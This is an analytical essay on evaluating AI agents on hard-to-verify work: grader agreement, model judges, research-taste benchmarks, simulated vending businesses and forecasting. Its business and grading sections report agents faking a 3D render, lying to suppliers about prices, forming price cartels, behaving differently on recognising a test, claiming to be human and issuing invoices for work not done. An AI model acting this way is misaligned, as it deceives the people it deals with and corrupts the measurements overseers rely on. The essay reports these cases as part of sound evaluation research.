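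Average rubric scores avoid the cut-off, but they don't show how failures are spread across tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and the best two scored 65% on average. This could mean that they finished two-thirds of the tasks, or that they left a third of every task undone. A manager could safely hand over much of the work in the first case and almost none in the second. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised the results of the 11 tasks as showing that AI could not yet do the staff's jobs.

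One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows how much a grade can depend on who writes the rubric. A user wants to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays, and asks for a quick check of the market first. GPT-6 Sol researched the market and mentioned that the property must be legally eligible, but it didn't look up whether local rules allow short-term rentals of a whole house. If they don't, the plan fails however good the market is. The model lost points for this omission because the people who wrote the rubric had thought of the rules. It would not have lost them under a rubric that covered only what the user had asked for.

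Such omissions were common even among strong models. In about 7 or 8% of scored parts, the four strong configurations lost points because they never looked into something the user needed. In another 9%, they found the relevant fact but left it out of the finished files or put it where the user was unlikely to notice it. The second kind would be especially hard for a user to catch, because nothing in the report would suggest that anything was missing.

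EverydayBench gives no sign that agents do worse when the result is more open-ended. Opus 5.5 passed 50% of the 16 tasks that involved looking something up and 69% of the 13 that involved building something to order. This is weak evidence about long work, because the groups are small and the agents usually finished in under ten minutes.

The same work can get a different score under the same rubric if it is graded later. Huang and colleagues regraded finished work after 30 days, and the average score fell from 69% to 61% because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed.

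### How far graders agree

Expert grading is only informative if experts agree, and raw agreement can be misleading. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent's work was acceptable. But almost all of the work failed, and two evaluators who each passed 4% of projects at random would agree 92% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two graders agree on a share p_o of cases, and would agree on a share p_e by chance given how often each of them uses each grade, then

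κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the example above, 94.4% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.27. Kappa can understate agreement when one verdict is very rare, and many of the failures were probably obvious, since 18% of the agents' work had corrupted files and 36% was incomplete. But the 94.4% figure is weak evidence that evaluators could agree about work of nearly professional quality. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

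GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one declared a tie. Chance alone would give at least 50% on that scale, so the agreement corrected for chance, the equivalent of kappa, is at most about 0.42. This is low for people with long experience of the same job. Two good accountants may want different things from the same report, though, so the disagreement doesn't mean the graders were careless.

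On EverydayBench, two people independently scored 72 parts of agents' work from 16 tasks. The kappa between them was 0.64, and the average kappa between the model judge and each person was 0.63. Huang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. The judge therefore applied the rubric about as consistently as a second person would. But the people and the judge used the same descriptions of a good answer, so the comparison can't show whether those descriptions were right. The judge did less well than a second person at deciding whether a web page supported a claim, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.81 between the two people.

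Experts can agree much less on other kinds of work. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, four experts had a kappa of 0.42 and split two against two on 26 of 190 items. The model judge agreed with individual experts about as much as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.40. Its kappa with the majority verdict was higher, at 0.54, but that figure leaves out the 26 tied items, which were the most disputed. When experts disagree this much, no study can show that a judge is more accurate than they are, because there is no better standard to measure it against.

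Graders differ over what to grade as well as how to grade it. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics for the same business cases. Each rubric had about 11 criteria, and two graders' rubrics typically differed in length by nearly four criteria. Still, the graders found all the automatically written rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable. So an expert's approval of a rubric doesn't mean the expert would have looked for the same things. The model judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the graders' own scores, where 1 would mean both put the work in the same order.

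### When a model does the grading

Model judges make it practical to grade thousands of pieces of work, and they catch many simple errors. Huang and colleagues planted 472 faults in agents' work, such as a changed price or a citation to the wrong page. Their judge caught 91% of the faults but also wrongly flagged 12% of unaltered claims. A judge that gave one overall score without a rubric caught 81%.

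The results were much worse when the Center for AI Safety tried to replace human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index. Its judge was an agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The researchers adjusted it until it passed about 3% of older models' work, as people had done, and then used it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | About 3% |
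| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the AI models almost correctly but greatly overrated the new ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, so the agent made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering one from the model. A grader can notice this only by opening the 3D file and looking at the shapes, which takes the same skill with design software that the agent lacked.

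If this is typical, model judges are least reliable on the work where they would be most useful. A judge that checks only surface features will give higher scores to agents as they get better at making work look finished, so measured progress on hard-to-verify work will be faster than real progress. Training would also reinforce these errors, because they are consistent.

Automatic graders may also share biases with the models they grade. GDPval's grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with human graders 66% of the time overall, but less often when grading strong OpenAI models.

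Asking several judges doesn't necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of rubrics made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people. Simpler questions may work better. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared 3,695 verdicts on research reports with human-reviewed labels, and all three model judges matched the labels better when they had two options than when they had three. However, a yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish a nearly right answer from a useless one.

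### What each kind of grading costs

| Grading | Cost for each piece of work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Very little, once somebody has written the tests | Requirements without a test, and damage done on the way to a correct result |
| Comparison by a professional (GDPval) | 109 minutes and $86 per comparison | Whether the preferred version is good enough to use |
| A client's verdict (Remote Labor Index) | Three evaluations of 11 minutes each | Flaws that take longer to find, and partial progress |
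| Rubric and model judge (EverydayBench) | A few model calls, after at least three people have designed the task's criteria | Needs that the rubric's authors overlooked, and faults the judge can't see |

Expert grading can cost more than the work itself. A GDPval task costs about $361 in a professional's time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model. At $86 each, these would cost $774, although a grader who already knows the task probably needs less time for the later ones. This makes reliability expensive to measure, since pass^8 requires eight attempts at every task and a grade for each.

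Users also need time to check an agent's work. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time a professional would save by reviewing the agent's result and redoing the task whenever that result wasn't better than a human's. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected total is about 360 minutes: 5 for the agent, 109 for the review and 246 for redoing failed tasks. The professional would have needed 404 minutes without the agent, so using it makes the work 12% faster.

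Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index have at most 20 minutes to grade an agent's work on a project, though the projects took freelancers 29 hours on average. That was enough when many agents submitted empty files or eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones. A better agent's mistakes may take an hour to find, and if the limit stays the same, evaluators will start to pass work that a client would later reject.

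## Tests of judgement that have no answer key

In the expert-graded studies, a client or employer had requested a particular product, so graders could compare the work with the request. Researchers can also test judgement directly, by asking a model which of two research proposals is better or how strong an argument is. Here graders have no request to check the answers against, and no event will settle the questions soon. The only available standard is expert opinion, so researchers score a model by how closely its answers match the experts'.

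### What agreement with experts measures

A model that matches an expert's answers 60% of the time may be much better or much worse than the expert, depending on how often experts agree with each other. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, each expert identifies it with probability *a*, and experts make mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

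A = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

and each is right with probability *a* = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. A model that identifies the better proposal with probability *m* matches a single expert with probability

M = *ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)

The table applies these formulas to a model that matches a single expert 60% of the time.

| How often two experts agree | How often each expert is right | How often the model is right |
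|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 91% |
| 68% | 80% | 67% |
| 77% | 87% | 64% |

If experts agree with each other 53% of the time, even a perfect judge would match a single expert only 62% of the time, so a score of 60% is close to the maximum. With 77% agreement, a perfect judge would score 87%. If the standard were the majority verdict of three such experts, a perfect judge would score about 95%.

The calculation fails if experts share the same mistakes. If most researchers overrate a fashionable method, a model that rates it correctly will lose points for disagreeing with them. Agreement with experts is therefore more useful for showing that a model is worse than they are than for showing that it is better.

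### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience gave the proposals overall scores from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored by four of them, first alone and then again after they discussed their disagreements in pairs.

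Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The discussion may have done little to increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Among judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement with researchers from the other pair rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before the discussion and 65 after, a rise of that size could easily be chance.

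For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller matched the labels 77% of the time.

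The benchmark therefore consists of unusually clear cases. A research group choosing among six promising experiments mostly faces close decisions, which TASTE leaves out. At least on this measure, models can't trail experts by much on decisions where experts barely agree with each other.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Every model except Fable 5 scored within two standard errors of the 50% expected from guessing.

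### How much 92 pairs can show

If the pairs are independent, the standard error of a 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%, well below the researchers' 77%. But the 77% is also an estimate, from 85 pairs, with a standard error of 4.6 points. The gap between the two scores is therefore 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 30.

The pairs aren't fully independent, since some proposals appear in up to ten of them. If this overlap halves the effective number of pairs, the interval for the gap widens to between −2 and 36 points. On the other hand, Fable 5 was the highest scorer of the 19 models, so luck probably raised its score. If each model had guessed at random once per pair, the best would have scored about 60% on average. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models in general trail researchers than that Fable 5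 trails them by a particular amount.

Differences between models are harder to establish. Two models' scores must differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant, or somewhat less if the models tend to be right on the same pairs. If one model were truly 10 points better than another, a comparison would detect the difference less than a third of the time.

Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Scores between roughly 40% and 60% could result from guessing. A score well under 40% would mean that a model consistently disagreed with the researchers' preferences, which would be more informative than random answers because users could correct for it.

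### Whether the comparison is fair

The 77% estimate for researchers leaves out ties, where they gave both proposals the same score, while models had to express a preference. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and researchers had guessed on those, the estimate would have been about 72%. Baig and colleagues think their method slightly underestimates agreement, however, because it compares scores from people who use the five-point scale differently.

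The selection of proposals may also put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 generated many candidates and helped to choose which ones the researchers would see. This probably removed proposals with flaws that Opus 4.6 could detect, leaving differences that are hard for it and similar models to judge. Models might do better on a random mixture of good and bad proposals.

Baig and colleagues found two biases in the models' answers. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That is about three pairs and would add only about 3 points to a score over all 92, so this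 bias explains little of the gap.

A commenter on the post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The models wrote short answers and, the commenter believed, couldn't search the web. More time would probably have helped the researchers, since 37% of the disagreements in their recorded discussions came from misreading a proposal, unclear text, uncertainty about how far proposals answered the question, or ignorance of earlier work.

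Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle many of these, so they don't show that research judgement is merely a matter of taste. A further 21% came from differences over how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality, which no experiment would resolve.

Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. Fable 5 was the only one of five models to improve with more reasoning both when comparing pairs of proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Showing models examples of researchers' earlier preferences helped some and hurt others, and the highest score in any of these trials was 66%. But models often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that learns to predict ten people's preferences this way could score well without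 becoming a better judge of research.

### Rating arguments and commenting on research notes

A larger test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), has over a thousand arguments from philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, created it, according to *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026). Experts and models each score the arguments, and the researchers compare the scores. Models have improved steadily over three years, and Todd calculates that they will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues.

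Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) tested it on LMCA and on Sunlight, an open-ended research task in which an agent investigates a question and writes a report. METR's November update also included a test of scoring philosophical arguments, on which models did worse than people.

LMCA is large enough to detect much smaller improvements than TASTE. If each argument gave one right-or-wrong answer, the standard error over a thousand arguments would be at most 1.6 percentage points. But matching human experts on such a test could still mean less than it seems.

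For example, suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.5. If their errors are independent, a perfect judge's scores would correlate at √0.5, or about 0.71, with either expert's. A model whose scores correlate at 0.6 with one expert's would predict that expert better than the other expert does. It could do this by learning the consensus view of each type of argument, because a consensus contains less random error than one person's opinion. Such a model would be useful for sorting familiar arguments, but its correlation doesn't show that it could assess an argument that breaks with the consensus. Averaging four experts' scores would raise the perfect judge's correlation with the standard from 0.71 to 0.89, but any errors the experts share would remain.

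RedwoodBench, another test from Redwood Research, gives models research notes about making AI systems behave as intended and asks for comments, which people grade. Todd reports a similar pattern of improvement. Commenting on notes is closer to a researcher's daily work than scoring an argument, because the model has to find the weak point as well as judge it. Comments may also be easier to grade, since a reader who missed a flaw can often recognise it once someone points it out, and two different comments can both be useful. But a model can comment well on a flawed plan without deciding whether a different plan would be better.

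### Designing evaluations for METR

In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. The task takes both judgement and invention, because a designer has to decide what is worth measuring, make the test hard to cheat on and predict whether the results will distinguish between models. Fully checking a design requires building the test and running it on many models, so a grade given beforehand is a prediction of how well the test will work.

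METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, which summarised a report by *MIT Technology Review*. The same article quotes METR as calling newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

Both statements could be true. An evaluation might meet a minimum standard of competence and still be of no use to METR, for instance because it measures something METR can already measure. "Borderline" also suggests that graders were unsure whether the designs met the standard. Models may therefore have made progress without becoming good enough for METR to hand over the work.

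To interpret either verdict, METR would need to know how its staff grade evaluations designed by people when the graders don't know who designed them. Specialists' first designs are often faulty too. When METR enlarged its own suite in January, it removed or revised 40% of its earlier tasks, even though they had been good enough to use.

### Making judgement checkable

Researchers can avoid relying on new expert opinions by using an outcome as a proxy for good judgement. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used existing reviews to label the 1,099 real research proposals in SoundnessBench, which tests whether models can recognise a flawed method before anyone puts time or computing power into it. Experts who saw only the proposal also judged 327 of them. This check is useful because the reviewers may have known things that the proposal didn't contain. If experts can't recover the reviewers' verdict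 from the proposal, a model's failure to do so is weak evidence of poor judgement.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) uses citations instead. It counts the citations a paper gains in successive periods, fits a straight line to the counts, ranks papers by the slope, and tests whether models can predict the ranking. Anyone can repeat the count, and it needs no experts. But citations also reflect an author's fame and a topic's popularity, and Mahajan and colleagues note that their measure favours practical improvements that many other projects can reuse. A model could do well by predicting what will be popular. It might also remember the papers from its training instead of predicting their ranking.

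TASTEval, from the research group P-zero, has a very different design from TASTE. As Todd describes it, a model designs experiments to improve some measurable result, such as how well another model performs after being trained for a specific task. A model that chooses better experiments reaches the same result with less computing power, and the amount saved is its score. No expert has to say which experiment looked most promising. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026.

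TASTEval comes closer to the choice among six experiments than anything in METR's timed suite, because the model must decide what to try before it knows the results. However, somebody else has chosen the goal and how to measure it, and the experiments have to be small enough to run. A research group often has to decide which goal is worth pursuing, and it may have enough computing power for only one attempt. Developers could also use compute saved as a training reward, so models may improve faster on TASTEval than at choices that have no such score.

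Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) measured results directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents worked on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Agents can beat researchers' ideas even though models do poorly at choosing between researchers' preferred proposals. One explanation is that an agent with a measurable target can try many ideas and keep whichever works, which is what pass@k rewards. If only 5% of its ideas succeed, an agent that tries 50 independent ones has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), compared with 5% if it can try only one. Agents can therefore rely on measurement instead of judgement when trials take little time and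 effort, but they lose this advantage when each trial takes months or nobody agrees on what counts as success.

The researchers' opinions could also be wrong. If the proposals that models preferred produced better results than the ones people preferred, a low score on TASTE would be a sign of better judgement by the models. Carrying out both proposals from a sample of pairs would test this, but it would be expensive. The fellowship projects on which the proposals were based lasted four months and had computing budgets of up to $15,000 a month. At the full budget, carrying out both proposals from ten pairs would cost $1.2 million in computing alone.

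### Whether judgement is catching up

Todd argues that people confuse models being worse at something with models failing to improve at it. In Todd's view, models are only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to verify and are improving quickly almost everywhere. Todd gives two reasons to expect this improvement to continue. First, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on less verifiable tasks but take longer. Second, skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to others.

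Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work, even though two of the six lead Epoch's general capabilities index. A pass mark like this shows whether models have reached a given level, but it can miss a lot of progress, since a model that improves from far below the mark to just below it still fails.

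LMCA provides Todd's best evidence, because it covers three years and has over a thousand items. But the 2028 date depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a model scores 40 points below experts one year, 30 the next and 22.5 the year after. A straight line through these invented numbers reaches zero about two and a half years after the last score. If the gap instead keeps shrinking by a quarter each year, 11 points will remain at that time. Three years of noisy scores may not be enough to tell which pattern is right. Lewis's objection to benchmark scores also applies here, since the last ten points before parity may represent a much larger improvement than the previous ten.

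Some of Todd's other examples measure demand more than judgement. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, possibly because the tools became cheaper or firms became more willing to try them. Todd also cites an estimate that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and bring in about 10% of revenue, so on average each earns less than half as much as another book. Their sales have grown from almost nothing since 2023, but partly because a book that takes days to produce can be worth publishing even with few readers.

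GPT-5.4 completed none of the legal tasks in Harvey's benchmark in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. These scores are better evidence that the work is improving, but they appear to come from different versions of the benchmark. Legal tasks also vary in how much judgement they need, and a total score doesn't show whether the gains came from finding the right documents or from deciding what to advise.

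TASTE gives little support for fast improvement. If models had started at chance in October 2025, when the earliest of the 19 models was released, and had gained 15 points a year, the newest should have scored about 65% by November 2026. Wang's results were at or below chance. This is also some evidence against Todd's claim that skills carry over, because models became far better at programming and mathematics during that period. Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. TASTEval's results suggest the opposite of TASTE's, but its scoring makes the result of each choice measurable.

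Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. The evidence on evaluation design supports this. Two grades given a year apart, "clearly below" and "borderline above", show a direction, but the distance between them can't be measured, so nobody can calculate a rate of improvement. TASTE has numbers, but too few pairs to compare one generation of models with the next. LMCA is the main exception, because detecting a trend there is less difficult than knowing what it measures.

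METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's performance on a task that involved training a small language model efficiently. METR did not extend that judgement to other kinds of task. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

Epoch AI warns only that the acceleration that came with reasoning models may not have extended to hard-to-verify work. Models could still be improving steadily at judgement without having sped up. Todd's description of LMCA scores as rising steadily, along a single trend from 2023, fits that possibility. A two- to threefold acceleration should appear as a bend in the curve. A proper test would be to fit LMCA scores with the same candidate curves that Epoch AI fitted to its four measures.

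The results on reasoning effort also bear on Epoch AI's warning. Part of reasoning models' advantage comes from the extra text they produce before answering, but only one of five models consistently benefited from this on TASTE. Longer reasoning may help less when a model can't check its conclusions, or most of these models may have lacked knowledge that reasoning couldn't supply.

It is also unclear whether agents do well on checkable software tasks because the results are checkable, because the tasks need few new ideas, or because companies train models on similar work. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several explanations for why agents are unusually strong at some tasks and found little or no support for any of them, which its author attributed mainly to the limits of the data and the method. The answer affects forecasts. If the main obstacle is a shortage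 of similar training tasks, companies may remove it by paying experts to create more, but more tasks alone won't be enough if the obstacle is the lack of a reliable score.

METR could test the trend better by saving the evaluations that each generation of models designs, mixing them with designs by its own staff, and having the same people grade all of them at once without knowing who or what produced them. Grading old and new work together would prevent standards from drifting as graders get used to better models. Including the staff's designs would also show how far the models still fall short of the staff.

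## Simulated businesses, strategy games and forecasts

If researchers can see how a decision turns out, they don't need an expert to judge it. A single result is weak evidence, because a good choice can turn out badly, but the combined result of several hundred choices is more informative. For example, an agent that runs a shop for a year has to decide what to stock, whom to buy from and what to charge, and researchers can judge those decisions as a whole by the final bank balance.

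Forecasts are also scored on outcomes, but the feedback comes more slowly. Running a shop is a long task, but the agent sees its sales every morning and can correct a bad price the next day. A forecast may take only minutes to make, but the forecaster can't find out whether it was right until the event happens or fails to happen. Neither task is both long and slow to give feedback, as setting a laboratory's research programme would be.

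### The vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents a simulated vending machine to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for the site. It finds wholesalers online, orders goods by email, sets prices and collects the cash, while a second agent stocks the machine. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from prices, variety, weather, season and day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at wholesale prices.

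Each step is easy, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can keep going for a long time. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, puts its length at 2,000 turns in a slide published by AI Engineer (2026). The slide lists the other benchmarks at 175 turns or fewer.

Each model had five runs, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. It increased its net worth in three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four but averaged only $907. Someone with a single machine might therefore prefer o3-mini, while someone who could run five and keep the most profitable would choose Sonnet.

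Most of the collapses began when an agent read an order's delivery date in an email, tried to stock the machine that morning before the order had arrived, and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but agents often treated it as a crisis. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini started typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and achieved nothing in its last 1,300 or so messages. Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business, noticed the date on a delivery email about 800 messages later, and started selling again.

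These failures don't seem to come from running out of memory. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory filled up. Across nine models, the day memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day sales stopped, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it had more memory. This is weak evidence, with five runs per model, but it is consistent with the results on chained programming requests, where agents failed without a long history to lose track of.

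The human baseline was one person, who had never seen the task and finished with $844 after five hours. o3-mini finished with more on average, but it also kept selling for longer, an average of 86 simulated days, while the person got through only 67. The person made about $5.14 of profit a day and o3-mini at most $4.73. Sonnet's average was well ahead by both measures. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt in repeated runs, but a single run can't show whether that is true.

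### Scores in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year, which takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It is also harder than the original benchmark, because some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait and switch, reliable ones can go out of business, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. Agents are now scored only on their bank balance. This change matters because only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini in the original benchmark ended with more than $500 in cash.

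The table combines the company's leaderboard with scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
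| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The best agents no longer seem to collapse halfway through a run. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. For the ten best models on its September leaderboard, the published range around each model's average was 5% to 19% of that average. This is good evidence that agents have become more reliable over long runs, at least when they get daily feedback. Improvement can be quick, since Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money, averaging $35, and Grok 4.7 made over $10,000.

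Small differences in rank mean little, because each average comes from only five or six runs. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the published ranges are ±$2,094 and ±$1,181. Halving this uncertainty would take four times as many runs. One run costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol but $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 20 runs with Astra would cost $16,200.

It is unclear how these scores compare with what people could earn. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. Gemini 4 Carbon earned about 26% of the $63,000. But skilled people might not find the strategy that the estimate assumes. The one person who played the original game never noticed that sales were higher on some days of the week, but Sonnet did. A fair comparison would need several experienced shopkeepers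 to play the full year with the same information as the agents.

### What a high balance can hide

Fable 5.2 is among the strongest models on general benchmarks, yet it came twelfth here. According to an explanation from Andon Labs relayed by 新智元, the model recognised the test and recalled the benchmark's paper, including the fact that every product has a fixed price elasticity and base level of sales. It treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as possible tricks. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the low score. The balance still partly measures how a model behaves when it treats its task as a test, which may differ from how it would run a real business.

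An agent can also make money in ways that no owner would want. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. A real wholesaler might check such claims, or stop dealing with a customer who makes them. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra made more money than all three and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

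In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, so the best price depends on what rivals charge, as in a strategy game. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. This is weak evidence that it is the better model, because if all three were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of four games about a third of the time. The average balances are better evidence, with GPT-6 Sol at $10,530 and the other two at $8,094 and $7,930. No humans played in these games, so the results rank the models only against each other.

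Competition also gives agents new ways to profit without judging the market well, such as fixing prices. The earlier Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Several other 2026 benchmarks use the same design for larger businesses. RetailBench simulates a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four online shops that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates vending operations at several sites. It points out that a final balance does little to explain why an agent succeeded, so it also scores separate parts of the work at each site and tracks how performance changes over time and as the business grows.

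### Real shops and real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch products, but lost money. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

Some of the trouble came from customers being able to talk to the shopkeeper, which they couldn't do in the original simulator. Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula that responded to prices. In the office, employees persuaded Claudius to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Claudius also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Futurism describes a similar shop in a newspaper's offices, with a second agent as its chief executive, that started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation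 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

In the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models and better tools made the shop profitable, according to The Decoder. People could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal errors. This suggests that agents can learn to handle stock and prices before they can handle people trying to take advantage of them. However, the models, tools and locations changed together, so we can't tell from the results which change made the shop profitable.

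Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets agents invent their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a way to take payments and a website. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

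| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All three models lost money over the 77 hours, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. The period was probably too short for profit to reflect good decisions, since many sound businesses lose money in their first three days. No human founders worked under the same rules, so the losses don't show that people would have done better.

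Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial with fewer rules. Seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything, and nearly all had spent most of the time idle by choice. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices before anyone paid, but if even one person had, Qwen would have had the highest revenue through fraud.

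### Forecasts and how to score them

Forecasts avoid the main weakness of tests such as TASTE, where the only standard is expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Epoch AI notes that models can't have memorised the outcomes in training, because nobody knows them yet.

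The benchmark has two kinds of question, each worth half of the overall score. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events such as elections. A computer program generates the dataset questions by filling in templates using sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is

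B = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a law will pass by June. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

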